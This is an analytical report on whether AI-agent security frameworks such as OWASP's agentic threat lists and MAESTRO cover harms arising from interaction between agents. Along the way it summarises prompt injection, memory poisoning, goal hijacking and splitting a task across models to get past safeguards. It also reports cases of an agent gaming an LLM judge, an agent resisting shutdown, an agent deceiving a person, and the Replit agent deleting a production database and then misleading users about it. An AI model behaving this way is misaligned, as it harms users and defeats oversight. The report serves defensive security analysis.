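# Whether security frameworks for AI agents can cover harm that arises from interaction between agents

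## What counts as an attack, and what interaction alone can produce

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and acts towards a goal. A security framework for AI agents is a catalogue of the threats they face, usually with safeguards against them. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, has one for agents; the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning as typical entries. MAESTRO is a threat taxonomy for systems of several agents. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for ways to measure and improve the security of agents.

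*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 frameworks and argues that most existing ones assume adversarial inputs that a defender can identify. But agents can also do damage when nobody attacks, for instance by exhausting a shared resource or passing on one another's mistakes. Whether frameworks designed for attacks can cover that damage depends partly on what distinguishes an attack from ordinary interaction.

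### Agents and groups of agents

The word "agent" is loosely defined. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM-based agent as a language model plus software scaffolding, such as tools, communication protocols and a memory that keeps context. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and concedes that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. It uses "principal" for the person, group or organisation that an agent acts for.

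*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either by communicating directly or by changing an environment they share. Two agents that never exchange messages still form a multi-agent system if they share memory or book seats on the same flights. The parts of older distributed software also interacted, but mostly through fixed protocols. Agents often communicate in free-form language, so a defender has fewer rules to check messages against.

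One owner may run all the agents, as in a company Reid and colleagues describe, where a personnel agent processes a new hire, an IT agent opens the accounts and a finance agent sets up the pay. Alternatively, each agent may have its own principal, as with two self-driving cars on the same road. This affects the remedies available, because no single principal can reconfigure all the agents in the second case.

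### What a threat model contains

The NIST *threat modeling* entry defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something, such as a piece of data, an application or an environment. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lays out the procedure. A team writes down what the system is for and what in it has value. It then diagrams how data flows between the parts and marks the trust boundaries between zones that deserve different levels of trust. For each element, the team asks what a capable attacker could do there and records each threat's actor, preconditions, action and consequences before turning to mitigations.

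A basic threat model has five parts: an asset, an adversary, a route, a violated requirement and a control. For an agent that reads and answers its owner's email, the asset is the correspondence and the adversary is someone who wants to read it. The route is prompt injection, in which a message contains a hidden instruction that the agent treats as an order. The violated requirement is that only the owner may see the mail. A control is a safeguard that prevents, detects or limits the harm; here it might be a permission setting that stops the agent from forwarding mail to strangers.

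Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines three standard security requirements. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can access data. Integrity means that only appropriate people can change data and resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that a system is ready when needed and performs acceptably.

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types whose initials form its name. Microsoft pairs each with the property it violates:

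- Spoofing is the impersonation of someone or something else, and it defeats authentication.
- Tampering is the unauthorised modification of data or code, a breach of integrity.
- Repudiation is the denial of an action by whoever performed it, which a system guards against by keeping evidence.
- Information disclosure exposes data to someone with no right to see it, a breach of confidentiality.
- Denial of service denies or degrades a service to its users, a breach of availability.
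- Elevation of privilege gives someone powers that nobody authorised.

Microsoft warns that the checklist is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, and it tells teams to challenge assumptions such as the belief that every authenticated user has benign intent. But agents can harm one another by accident even when that assumption is true.

Security risk assessment as a whole can cover accidents as well as attacks, but threat modelling in the narrow sense presupposes an adversary. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of a NIST guide, lets an assessor include non-adversarial sources of threat, and the *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* lists accidental and environmental sources alongside malicious people. Even Microsoft's guide has teams ask what happens if a component they rely on becomes unavailable, without mentioning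 an attacker. But its template for a well-written threat begins with the threat actor who exploits the vulnerability, and an accident has no such actor.

### Attacks and emergent dynamics

An attack on an agent is a deliberate act by an adversary that makes the agent, or a channel it relies on, break a security requirement. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary, similarly defines an attack as malicious activity. An agent that leaks a file because of a programming error has broken a requirement without being attacked.

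An emergent dynamic is a pattern in a group's behaviour that comes from interaction and does not appear when each agent runs alone. Reid and colleagues state the practical consequence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that checking the safety of each part does not establish that the whole is safe.

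Emergent performance dynamics change how well a group of agents does its task, for better or worse. Emergent adversarial dynamics work against an agent, its principal or a third party, even though no outside attacker caused them. A single case can be both.

In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Hammond and colleagues mention the episode as amusing and harmless, so it was only a performance dynamic. The company agents described above could cause harm without performing any worse. Suppose the personnel agent sends a new hire's whole file to the IT agent, which copies it into a ticket that the entire department can read. The accounts open on time and the pay arrives, but the employee's salary and medical notes are exposed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that this kind of exposure can happen without an adversary,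 as agents transform information and pass it along. When pricing algorithms at rival petrol stations drift towards high prices, they both change performance and cause harm, because the stations earn more and drivers pay more.

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows why attacks can be hard to separate from emergent behaviour. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned how prompt injection works, then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the model was led to expect another language model as the judge, it tried to subvert the scoring in 4% of cases, and the judge returned scores of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 10. It never tried this when it was led to expect a human judge. The training documents had supplied the technique, so the result is weak evidence that a model would discover it unaided.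 Still, any security engineer would recognise this as an attack on the judge, even though no outsider launched it.

The *appendix c glossary of terms*, which reproduces NIST's wording, defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that conducts or intends detrimental activities. The definition does not list software, so under it the reviewing model was not an adversary. The episode counts as an emergent adversarial dynamic, since it worked against the judge and vanished once a human took the judge's place. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include a wider range of potential attackers, from states and criminals to agents that misbehave unintentionally. This lets a threat model cover more harms, but it also means that the term "attacker" does not reliably indicate that anybody meant harm.

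### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, the researchers fine-tuned one model on US driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The comparison changes both the fine-tuning and whether the rules conflict, so a pair trained on the same country's rules would make a cleaner baseline. There is little doubt about the mechanism, though, since either rule works if everyone follows it.

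Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. This broad definition covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning one where an alternative would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. It includes both war and overfishing. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which 15 language models managed a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

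Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically between sellers at the expense of buyers. It can arise without developers intending it, if their systems learn that colluding is advantageous.

Hammond and colleagues list security as one of seven risk factors, the mechanisms through which failures come about. The other six are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, and emergent agency (goals or capabilities that the group has but none of its members has). They add that a security failure, which involves an adversary, can end in miscoordination or collusion as well as in conflict. We therefore cannot tell whether there was an attack just from knowing which of these three outcomes occurred.

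### One outage with two causes

A hypothetical booking service fails when it receives more than 200 requests a second. Its terms of use allow each client 10 a second, but nothing enforces the limit. An attacker could cause an outage by sending 500 requests a second. Users would see the same outage if 50 honest agents each sent their permitted 10 in the same second, even though there would be no adversary.

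The language of STRIDE seems to fit both versions. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a table based on a textbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack, defines denial of service as "absorbing resources needed to provide service", and the honest agents do that. Both versions involve the same asset and violate the same requirement, availability. But the honest overload has no one to list as the threat actor and no path that someone chose in order to do harm.

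Inspecting the agents one at a time would not help, because each uses only 5% of the capacity. Twenty agents fill it exactly, and the twenty-first brings the service down, though it is no different from the rest. The requirement that fails is that the sum of all the requests stay at or below 200. This is a group property, meaning a requirement on the whole set of agents that nobody can check by looking at one agent alone. It meets the definition of emergent dynamics, even though it involves only simple addition.

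The remedies differ as well. Enforcing the service's limit of 10 stops a flood from a single client but changes nothing for the honest agents, which already obey that limit. A limit of 4 would keep 50 agents within 200, but it would also hold an agent to 4 when the other 49 are idle. A cap on the total, with a queue for the surplus, would keep the service up in both versions, although in the flood the attacker's requests would still crowd out the honest ones.

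If the attacker opens 50 accounts and sends 10 requests a second from each, the traffic can look exactly like that of the honest agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that identical damage can have different sources of intent, and that the source determines where to intervene. Here the operator should close the accounts if they belong to an attacker and share out capacity if they belong to honest agents, but the request log may not show which is the case.

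In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the honest overload is miscoordination if one owner runs all 50 agents for a common purpose. It is conflict if the agents have 50 owners who each want as many bookings as possible, because every agent would have had service at 4 requests a second, but none does at 10.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions separate the elements that the outage mixes together. They come from no published framework.

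1. Was there an attacker?
2. Did someone compromise an agent, or did anyone break a rule?
3. Would the harm appear if each agent ran alone?
4. Which control would have stopped it, and does a framework list that control?

Whether a harm involves an attacker, whether it breaks a rule, and whether it depends on several systems are separate questions. An agent with a bug may exceed its limit, which breaks a rule without any attacker. An attack may also need several systems to succeed. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which a user who wanted vulnerable code split the job between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one whose safeguards the user had bypassed. The capable model did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weaker one did the parts that the capable model would refuse. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, while single models succeeded less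 than 3% of the time.

| Question | The flood | The 50 honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | Yes | No |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | The attacker broke the limit of 10 a second | Neither |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | Yes, one flooding client is enough | No, each uses 5% of capacity |
| Control that would have stopped it? | An enforced limit per client | A cap or shared quota for the total |

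Even in this small example, the hardest question to answer is whether a framework lists the control. STRIDE lists threats and leaves the choice of controls to the designer. Microsoft's guide recommends ten design practices, including least privilege and monitoring, but doesn't mention a per-client limit or a cap on total requests. A team that works through denial of service with an attacker in mind would probably arrive at the per-client limit, but nothing in the exercise would lead it to add up the requests of well-behaved clients.

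## What OWASP's agent threat lists cover

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project grew out of a similar list for applications built on language models. The project's Agentic Security Initiative maintains two lists of threats to AI agents. Researchers, security firms and companies that use agents contribute to the lists, and OWASP (2025) reported more than 100 contributors when it announced the newer one.

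The older list is OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), first issued in February 2025 and revised as version 1.1 that December. It describes 17 threats, T1 to T17, and sets out countermeasures in six "playbooks". OWASP (2025) released the newer list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. It names ten priorities, ASI01 to ASI10. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by Sotiropoulos (2026), co-lead of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, presents the Top 10 as a guide to the main risks that builds on the earlier work. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, calls version 1.1 a minor update that brings the older list into line with the newer one. The two lists are still numbered differently, so T7 is misaligned behaviour while ASI07 is insecure communication between agents.

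The December 2025 definitions still appear to be current. The later resources on OWASP's Top 10 page, dated November 2026, include two parts of a data security guide. OWASP had also listed a second version of its developer guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*, for that month. Its release is unconfirmed, and a guide to building agents would more likely add controls than redefine the threats.

### All 27 entries

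OWASP describes threat modelling as the analysis of a system "from an adversarial perspective", and most of its definitions take that perspective. The table condenses every entry in both lists. Entries T1 to T17 follow the main threat table in version 1.1, and entries ASI01 to ASI10 follow the definitions in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), an account by a member of the list's review board. OWASP does not label its entries by whether they need an attacker, so the last column is an interpretation of the wording.

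| Entry | Short definition | Does the definition require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | Someone plants false or malicious data in an agent's memory | Yes |
| T2 Tool misuse | Attackers trick an agent into abusing tools it may use | Yes |
| T3 Privilege compromise | Attackers exploit weak management of permissions | Yes |
| T4 Resource overload | Someone targets computing power, memory or services to slow or stop the system | Yes |
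| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | An attack exploits a model's plausible falsehoods, which then spread | Yes, but not throughout version 1.1 |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Attackers redirect an agent's goals or plans | Yes |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An agent does harm by deceiving or by misreading its goal | No, but version 1.1 also defines it as an attack |
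| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor logging leaves nobody able to trace an agent's actions | No |
| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | Attackers act under the identity of an agent or a user | Yes |
| T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | Someone exploits the limited attention of human reviewers | Yes |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | Attackers get malicious code to run where an agent runs its own | Yes |
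| T12 Agent communication poisoning | Attackers manipulate the channels between agents | Yes |
| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | Malicious or compromised agents act outside normal monitoring | Yes |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | Adversaries exploit delegation and trust between agents | Yes |
| T15 Human manipulation | Attackers use an agent to mislead a person who trusts it | Yes |
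| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | Attacks target the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other | Yes |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | Harmful models, libraries or tools give an attacker a way in | Yes |
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Attackers change an agent's objectives, tasks or decisions | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | No |
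| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegation and inherited roles to gain access | Yes |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Third-party components may be malicious, compromised or altered in transit | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Attackers exploit code generation or tool access to run code of their own | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Adversaries plant misleading data that biases later reasoning | Yes |
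| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak checks on messages allow interception, spoofing or manipulation | Yes for the harm, no for the weakness |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A single fault spreads between agents and grows into system-wide harm | No |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Adversaries or misaligned designs exploit a person's trust | No |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Malicious or compromised agents depart from their function or scope | Yes, but OWASP's own example has none |

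By these definitions alone, 15 of the 17 older threats and seven of the ten newer risks require an attacker. Both lists include tool misuse, but T2 covers it only when an attacker tricks the agent into it, while ASI02 also covers an agent that deletes valuable data through its own bad choice.

Five entries describe harm that can occur without an attacker: T7, T8, ASI02, ASI08 and ASI09. Only ASI08 is specifically about several agents. The others concern an agent's own strategy, the records of what it did, its use of tools, or a person who trusts it too much.

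### Errors that spread

Language models sometimes generate plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. OWASP describes T5 as an attack that exploits this tendency, and all four T5 scenarios in its detailed taxonomy involve an attacker. In one, the attacker plants a false treatment guideline in a medical agent's responses, and later recommendations build on it.

Elsewhere in version 1.1, OWASP describes cascading hallucination as something that can happen without an attacker. In one example, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. In another, a home-security agent invents a threshold and tells other devices that failed access attempts are low-risk. A team that relied on the word "attack" in the threat's name could leave both cases out of its threat model.

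ASI08 resolves the ambiguity by starting from the fault. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP's definition covers "a single fault" that propagates across agents and compounds, and lists hallucination, malicious input, a corrupted tool and poisoned memory as possible faults. Sotiropoulos gives an example from cyber defence in which a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The defence agents that receive its alert isolate networks and shut down services, so the organisation causes its own outage. He says the alert could be hallucinated or injected by an attacker.

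His explanation of how such cascades happen mentions only attackers who inject forged content. But it repeats his slide on memory poisoning almost word for word, so he more likely copied the text by mistake than meant to narrow ASI08.

ASI08 therefore covers honest errors that spread, but it less clearly covers harm that arises without an error. In the honest version of the booking-service outage, every request was valid and no agent passed a mistake to another. An assessor could call the service's missing cap a fault, but that fault did not spread from agent to agent, as OWASP's definition describes.

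### Two definitions of misaligned behaviour

Version 1.1 contains two incompatible accounts of T7. In the threat table, OWASP writes that T7 arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP says this differs from hallucination because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning and not just from random error. In the taxonomy, however, OWASP writes that T7 occurs when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or exploit an AI's tendency to bypass constraints.

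The five scenarios directly below the attacker-based definition don't fit it, because none mentions an attacker. In one, a stock-trading agent breaks the rules to meet a profit target. In another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody can shut it down. In a third, an agent claims to have impaired vision to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from machines.

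The worked examples at the end of the document also differ on whether T7 comes from an attacker or from the agent itself. For an office assistant, OWASP describes an attacker who gets the assistant to email data out while it shows the user an ordinary summary. For home security, OWASP describes an agent that approves suspicious access requests because it puts convenience ahead of safety. The expense-claims example includes both, with a risk line about an AI that alters its own logic and an illustration about an attacker who exploits the system's processing targets.

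This looks more like uneven editing than a deliberate choice, since the same document also gives the number of playbooks as five but contains six. Still, the difference affects what a security team would test. A team using the definition in the threat table would test whether an agent pursues its goal by unacceptable means when nobody interferes, while a team using the definition in the taxonomy could test only for prompt injection. The playbook for T7 supports the second approach, because its stated goal is to prevent attackers from manipulating an AI's intent.

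Even the broader definition leaves out how agents affect one another. The model that tried to subvert its judge in Hammond and colleagues' experiment would count as T7 under the threat table because it took a disallowed route to a high score. But it did so only when it expected its judge to be another language model, and T7 has no place to record that condition. The honest booking agents would not count, since none of them deceived anyone or misread its goal.

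### Messages between agents

OWASP's threat table and taxonomy both define communication poisoning (T12) as requiring an attacker. OWASP's scenarios include forged consensus messages, deliberate transmission delays and false data that spreads through the network. An agent that reports something false by mistake can spread false data in the same way, but this is not communication poisoning in OWASP's sense.

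ASI07 is harder to classify because OWASP defines it by what is missing. In Resilient Cyber's wording, exchanges between agents "lack proper authentication, integrity, or semantic validation". Authentication establishes who sent a message, and semantic validation checks whether its content makes sense and suits the task. A system can lack all three even when no one is attacking it. But the definition also names the consequences as interception, spoofing and manipulation, which all require someone to carry them out. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, so that other agents send it their coordination messages.

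Neither entry fits the case of the new hire's file, which the personnel agent sent in full and the IT agent then exposed. The file was accurate, the channel worked, and the message reached the intended agent. Semantic validation might have stopped this if it had checked whether the recipient needed the information, which OWASP's definition would allow but does not require.

### Rogue agents

T13 covers agents that OWASP's threat table calls "malicious or compromised", which the taxonomy traces to adversaries or compromised components. In one of its scenarios, several rogue agents send excessive task requests at the same moment and exhaust the system's computing resources. This resembles the flood in the booking example. Honest agents could have the same effect, but T13 would not apply to them.

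Published summaries of ASI10, the corresponding entry in the Top 10, differ on whether it applies only to agents that have been compromised. Fidelis Security includes drift that "emerged on its own". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to agents that are compromised or misaligned. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes the entry as covering an agent's behavior after it has diverged, whatever the cause, and lists outside compromise as one possibility.

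OWASP's definition is narrower. As Resilient Cyber reports it, ASI10 concerns "Malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". An agent that drifts by itself is not compromised, and calling it malicious would stretch the word. The project's leaders nonetheless use the entry more broadly. Sotiropoulos lists behavioural drift as a cause alongside repeated injections and compromised components, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate ASI10 with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

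Both cite an incident at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. In Sotiropoulos's account, the agent imagined a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent, but the incident was placed in two categories whose definitions assume an attacker. One is supply chain attacks, where version 1.1 files it. OWASP defines that category by adversaries who compromise upstream components, but the causes it names for the incident are poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation, and prompts that nobody had validated.

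The summaries also use "emergent" for something other than harm from interaction between agents. Snyk's *Rogue agents* warns of emergent behaviour in a series of actions by an agent over time, where each action looks reasonable but the pattern is dangerous. A control that checks actions in isolation will miss it. Checks on individual agents can similarly miss harm that a group causes in combination. But ASI10 still requires an agent to depart from its function or scope. The Top 10 does mention collusion, which Resilient Cyber describes as a way for rogue agents to reach malicious objectives. Under any of these readings, the definition excludes agents that stay within their instructions and still produce a bad result together.

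### A taxonomy that starts with one agent

OWASP guides the reader of version 1.1 through six questions about a system:

1. Does the agent work out its own steps?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools?
4. Does it rely on authentication?
5. Does it need human involvement?
6. Does the system rely on several interacting agents?

OWASP begins with weaknesses in individual agents, such as memory poisoning and excessive permissions, because it believes system-wide risks often start there. These weaknesses then scale as agents trust each other and depend on one another's work.

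This theory fits many attacks. If an attacker poisons one agent's memory and three others rely on its answers, an assessor can find the original weakness by studying the first agent and then follow its outputs. The assessor can often trace accidental errors that spread in the same way, if they look for mistakes as well as attacks.

The procedure works less well when the harm does not originate in a single agent. An assessor who examined one of the 50 booking agents could answer the first five questions without finding anything wrong, and so would have no weakness to scale up. The sixth question leads to three threats, T12, T13 and T14, but each involves an adversary or a compromised agent, so the assessor would finish without recording the overload.

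OWASP's multi-agent architecture adds to the difficulty. It is the single-agent architecture with communication between agents and, optionally, a coordinator, so it leaves out agents that interact only by competing for the same seats or servers. OWASP mentions a marketplace of buyer and seller agents among its design patterns, but its three worked threat models cover an office assistant, a home-security system and an expense-claims process, and none involves agents bargaining for rival owners. OWASP treats multi-agent systems at greater length in a separate guide.

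### Mitigations that work without an attacker

Many of OWASP's controls are useful beyond the threats they are listed under. How widely a control applies depends on whether it detects an intruder or the harm itself.

Controls on identity and message integrity depend most on there being an attacker. For T12, OWASP recommends cryptographic message authentication. For ASI07, Resilient Cyber lists digital signatures, fixed protocol versions, and session identifiers and timestamps that stop old messages from being replayed. In the cyber-defence example, these controls would block a forged alert but not the hallucinated one, because the detection agent did send it and nobody changed it.

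Checks on content would work in both versions. For T5, OWASP recommends comparing several sources and requiring a second validation before an agent's claim feeds into a critical decision. It also proposes checking claims before agents store them in long-term memory, and being able to roll memory back if a claim turns out to be false. A second sensor that shows normal traffic would be evidence against the alert, whether the cause was a hallucination or an intruder. But the second source has to be independent, because another agent that reads the first one's report may simply repeat it. OWASP also concedes that validation has the same scaling problem as human review, since people cannot keep up with everything that agents produce.

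Containment limits what a bad output can do, whatever its cause. For ASI08, Resilient Cyber lists fault-tolerant design, strong isolation, tool access that expires after one use, and human approval of outputs. Sotiropoulos adds throttles and the separation of agents into segments. If the defence agents needed approval to isolate more than one part of the network, the false alert would cause a smaller outage, but the response to a real alert would be slower.

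For T7, T13 and ASI10, OWASP relies heavily on monitoring behaviour. It recommends that operators watch for agents acting outside their policies, isolate them and revoke their privileges. For T7, it also recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks, requiring human confirmation of high-risk actions, and testing whether an agent's outputs match its expected reasoning. These measures can catch an agent that has gone wrong by itself. A confirmation step could have stopped the Replit agent from deleting the database. But monitoring for deviation can detect little when the harmful behaviour is also normal, as with the booking agents.

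The Top 10 also introduces the principle of least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting what the agent may decide and do without asking. For example, a coding agent might need permission to change a database, but it could be required to propose deletions and wait for a person to carry them out. This restriction protects against both malicious and hallucinated instructions.

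Least agency helps with group harm only where less autonomy for each agent also means less harm overall. Requiring the defence agents to ask before shutting anything down would help. But the booking agents already have a narrow task and a fixed limit, and a reviewer who assessed each agent separately would have no reason to reduce its autonomy further.

In its playbook on tool execution, OWASP tells operators to track cumulative resource consumption across agents and to prevent several agents from collectively overloading a system. It also recommends limiting simultaneous requests to modify a system, because a mass of them could "inadvertently" cause a denial of service. Neither measure depends on anyone's intent. Under the first, the booking service's operator would add up the traffic of all 50 agents. The owner of a single agent could not do this, because that owner sees only that agent's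 traffic.

Teams could miss this control because OWASP lists it as a defence against T4, resource overload, which the taxonomy describes as attackers deliberately exhausting an agent's resources. A team that considers only who might attack its service could dismiss T4 as unlikely and skip the one control in either list that fits overload without an attacker.

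## MAESTRO, other frameworks and the audits of their gaps

OWASP's threat lists begin with a single agent and cover groups last. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, made interaction between agents one of the starting points for his framework, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that issues security guidance, published it in February 2025.

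Huang reviews six older methods, including STRIDE, and argues that they neglect what happens between agents. He names risks such as collusion, where agents secretly coordinate towards a malicious goal such as manipulating prices, and competition, where agents exploit one another's weaknesses or compete for resources and "inadvertently create a harmful outcome". That last phrase describes the 50 honest booking agents well. MAESTRO therefore starts from a wider view of harm than OWASP's lists, although most of its catalogue is about attackers.

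### The seven layers

Huang divides an agent system into seven layers, with the model at the bottom and the marketplace at the top.

| Layer | What belongs to it | One threat that Huang lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Foundation models | The language model or other AI at the core of an agent | Inputs crafted to fool the model |
| 2 Data operations | Databases, and pipelines that fetch documents for the model | Tampering with stored data |
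| 3 Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agents | Overwhelming those servers |
| 5 Evaluation and observability | Tools for testing and monitoring agents | Logs that expose sensitive data |
| 6 Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including agents that do security work | Biased security agents that protect some systems poorly |
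| 7 Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet applications and users | False reviews that promote a malicious agent |

He lists about 50 threats in all, most of which involve an attacker or a malicious component. Most of the exceptions are in the upper layers. For example, a misconfigured dashboard can leak data, and an inaccurate description of an agent's abilities can lead people to rely too much on the agent.

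Agents with different owners interact in layer 7, so harm that arises between them would most naturally belong there. The layer's 13 threats include impersonated agents, tampered registries and attackers who manipulate an agent's pricing. The list omits collusion and harmful competition, even though Huang names both as gaps he wants to fill. An analyst working through it would check whether someone had tampered with a petrol station's prices, but not whether two stations' prices were drifting up together.

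### The procedure and its cross-layer step

Huang's procedure has six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers, and define what each agent can do, what its goals are and how it interacts.
2. Go through each layer's threats and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers, by considering how a weakness in one could affect another.
4. Rate the likelihood and impact of each threat.
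5. Plan mitigations, with the highest-priority threats first.
6. Put the mitigations in place, keep monitoring, and update the threat model as the system changes.

Step 3 finds attack routes that an analyst could miss by studying each layer separately. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4) and plants malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1).

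Some of Huang's cross-layer threats can also occur by accident. He defines data leakage as the exposure of sensitive data from one layer through another. This definition fits the exposure of the new hire's file, which OWASP's entries on agent messages did not cover. A "goal misalignment cascade", in which one agent's misaligned goal spreads to others, could also start without an attacker, although his example involves poisoned data.

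The procedure would only partly help an analyst find the problem in the booking service. In step 1, a careful analyst might note that 50 agents may each send 10 requests a second. Step 2 leads to denial of service in layer 4, which Huang defines as overwhelming the resources that support agents. But in his example of overload, an attacker floods an agent, and his remedies are rate limits and load balancing. The honest agents already obey a rate limit. Load balancing, which spreads requests over several servers, would help only if some servers had spare capacity. The procedure doesn't include multiplying 50 by 10 and comparing the result with 200.

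Developers who have automated MAESTRO also look for a point of origin. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a scanner that traces each finding to the layer where the behaviour begins and then follows how it spreads. This works for a poisoned memory or a hallucinated alert, but less well for the overload, which begins with 50 individually acceptable actions at once.

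The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The Alliance still introduces the danger with the example of compromised agents, which it compares to insiders with legitimate credentials. OWASP uses the original seven layers in AIVSS, its system for scoring agent risks.

### How OWASP's multi-agent guide applies MAESTRO

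OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, released on 23 April 2025, applies the threats from OWASP's older list to systems of several agents, using MAESTRO's layers to structure the search. An open-source playbook called agentic-threat-modeling turns the guide and MAESTRO into a ten-phase process.

The guide's three worked examples, as summarised in agentic-threat-modeling's *Case Studies*, are an expense-claims agent, a group of agents that trade on blockchains, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They are plausible scenarios, not records of incidents. Several of the threats can arise without an attacker. The expense agent may approve a receipt one time and flag it the next, because a language model does not always give the same answer. A trading agent with a bug can get stuck in a loop, paying a fee for every transaction.

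"Emergent Collusion" is the example that most clearly comes from interaction. Several trading agents respond independently to market signals, their reactions reinforce one another, and the price of a token crashes. The name is misleading because the agents do not cooperate. The playbook numbers this threat T38, but agentic-threat-modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* warns that its numbers from T16 upwards are its own. They conflict with T16 and T17 in OWASP's current list.

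For agents that handle money, the playbook recommends hard spending limits and circuit breakers, which halt activity when it becomes dangerous. A limit on each agent would contain an agent stuck in a loop, but it might not prevent a market crash, because a hundred agents can all sell within their limits at the same moment. A circuit breaker on the whole market could stop the crash, but only the exchange's operator could install it.

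So for this one emergent dynamic, an analyst gets a scenario and at least the beginnings of a control. The general guidance is thinner. In agentic-threat-modeling's *Layers*, emergent behaviour is part of the cross-layer analysis, which consists of four questions:

- Can a compromise in one layer cascade to others?
- Are there "confused deputies", meaning programs that someone can trick into misusing their authority?
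- Can someone chain trust relationships together to gain more access?
- Do biases amplify across layers?

Only the question about bias clearly concerns harm without an intruder. The questions are also about layers, and a threat can cross layers within a single agent. In the pattern that the playbook ranks as most dangerous in its case studies, a single expense agent invents a rule, retrieves text that seems to support it, and approves a claim. Conversely, the 50 booking agents can cause an outage even though they all belong to the same layer.

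The forms are also designed around an attacker. Phase 3 of the process analyzes threat actors, and the threat card in agentic-threat-modeling's *Templates* has fields for the attack vector and what the attacker needs. An analyst could leave those blank for the flash crash, but the card has no fields for relevant factors such as how many agents react to the same signal. agentic-threat-modeling's *Overview* lists coordination failures, including deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another indefinitely. It describes them as exploitable vulnerabilities "when an adversary can influence timing or ordering", so a deadlock that arises without an adversary remains a reliability problem.

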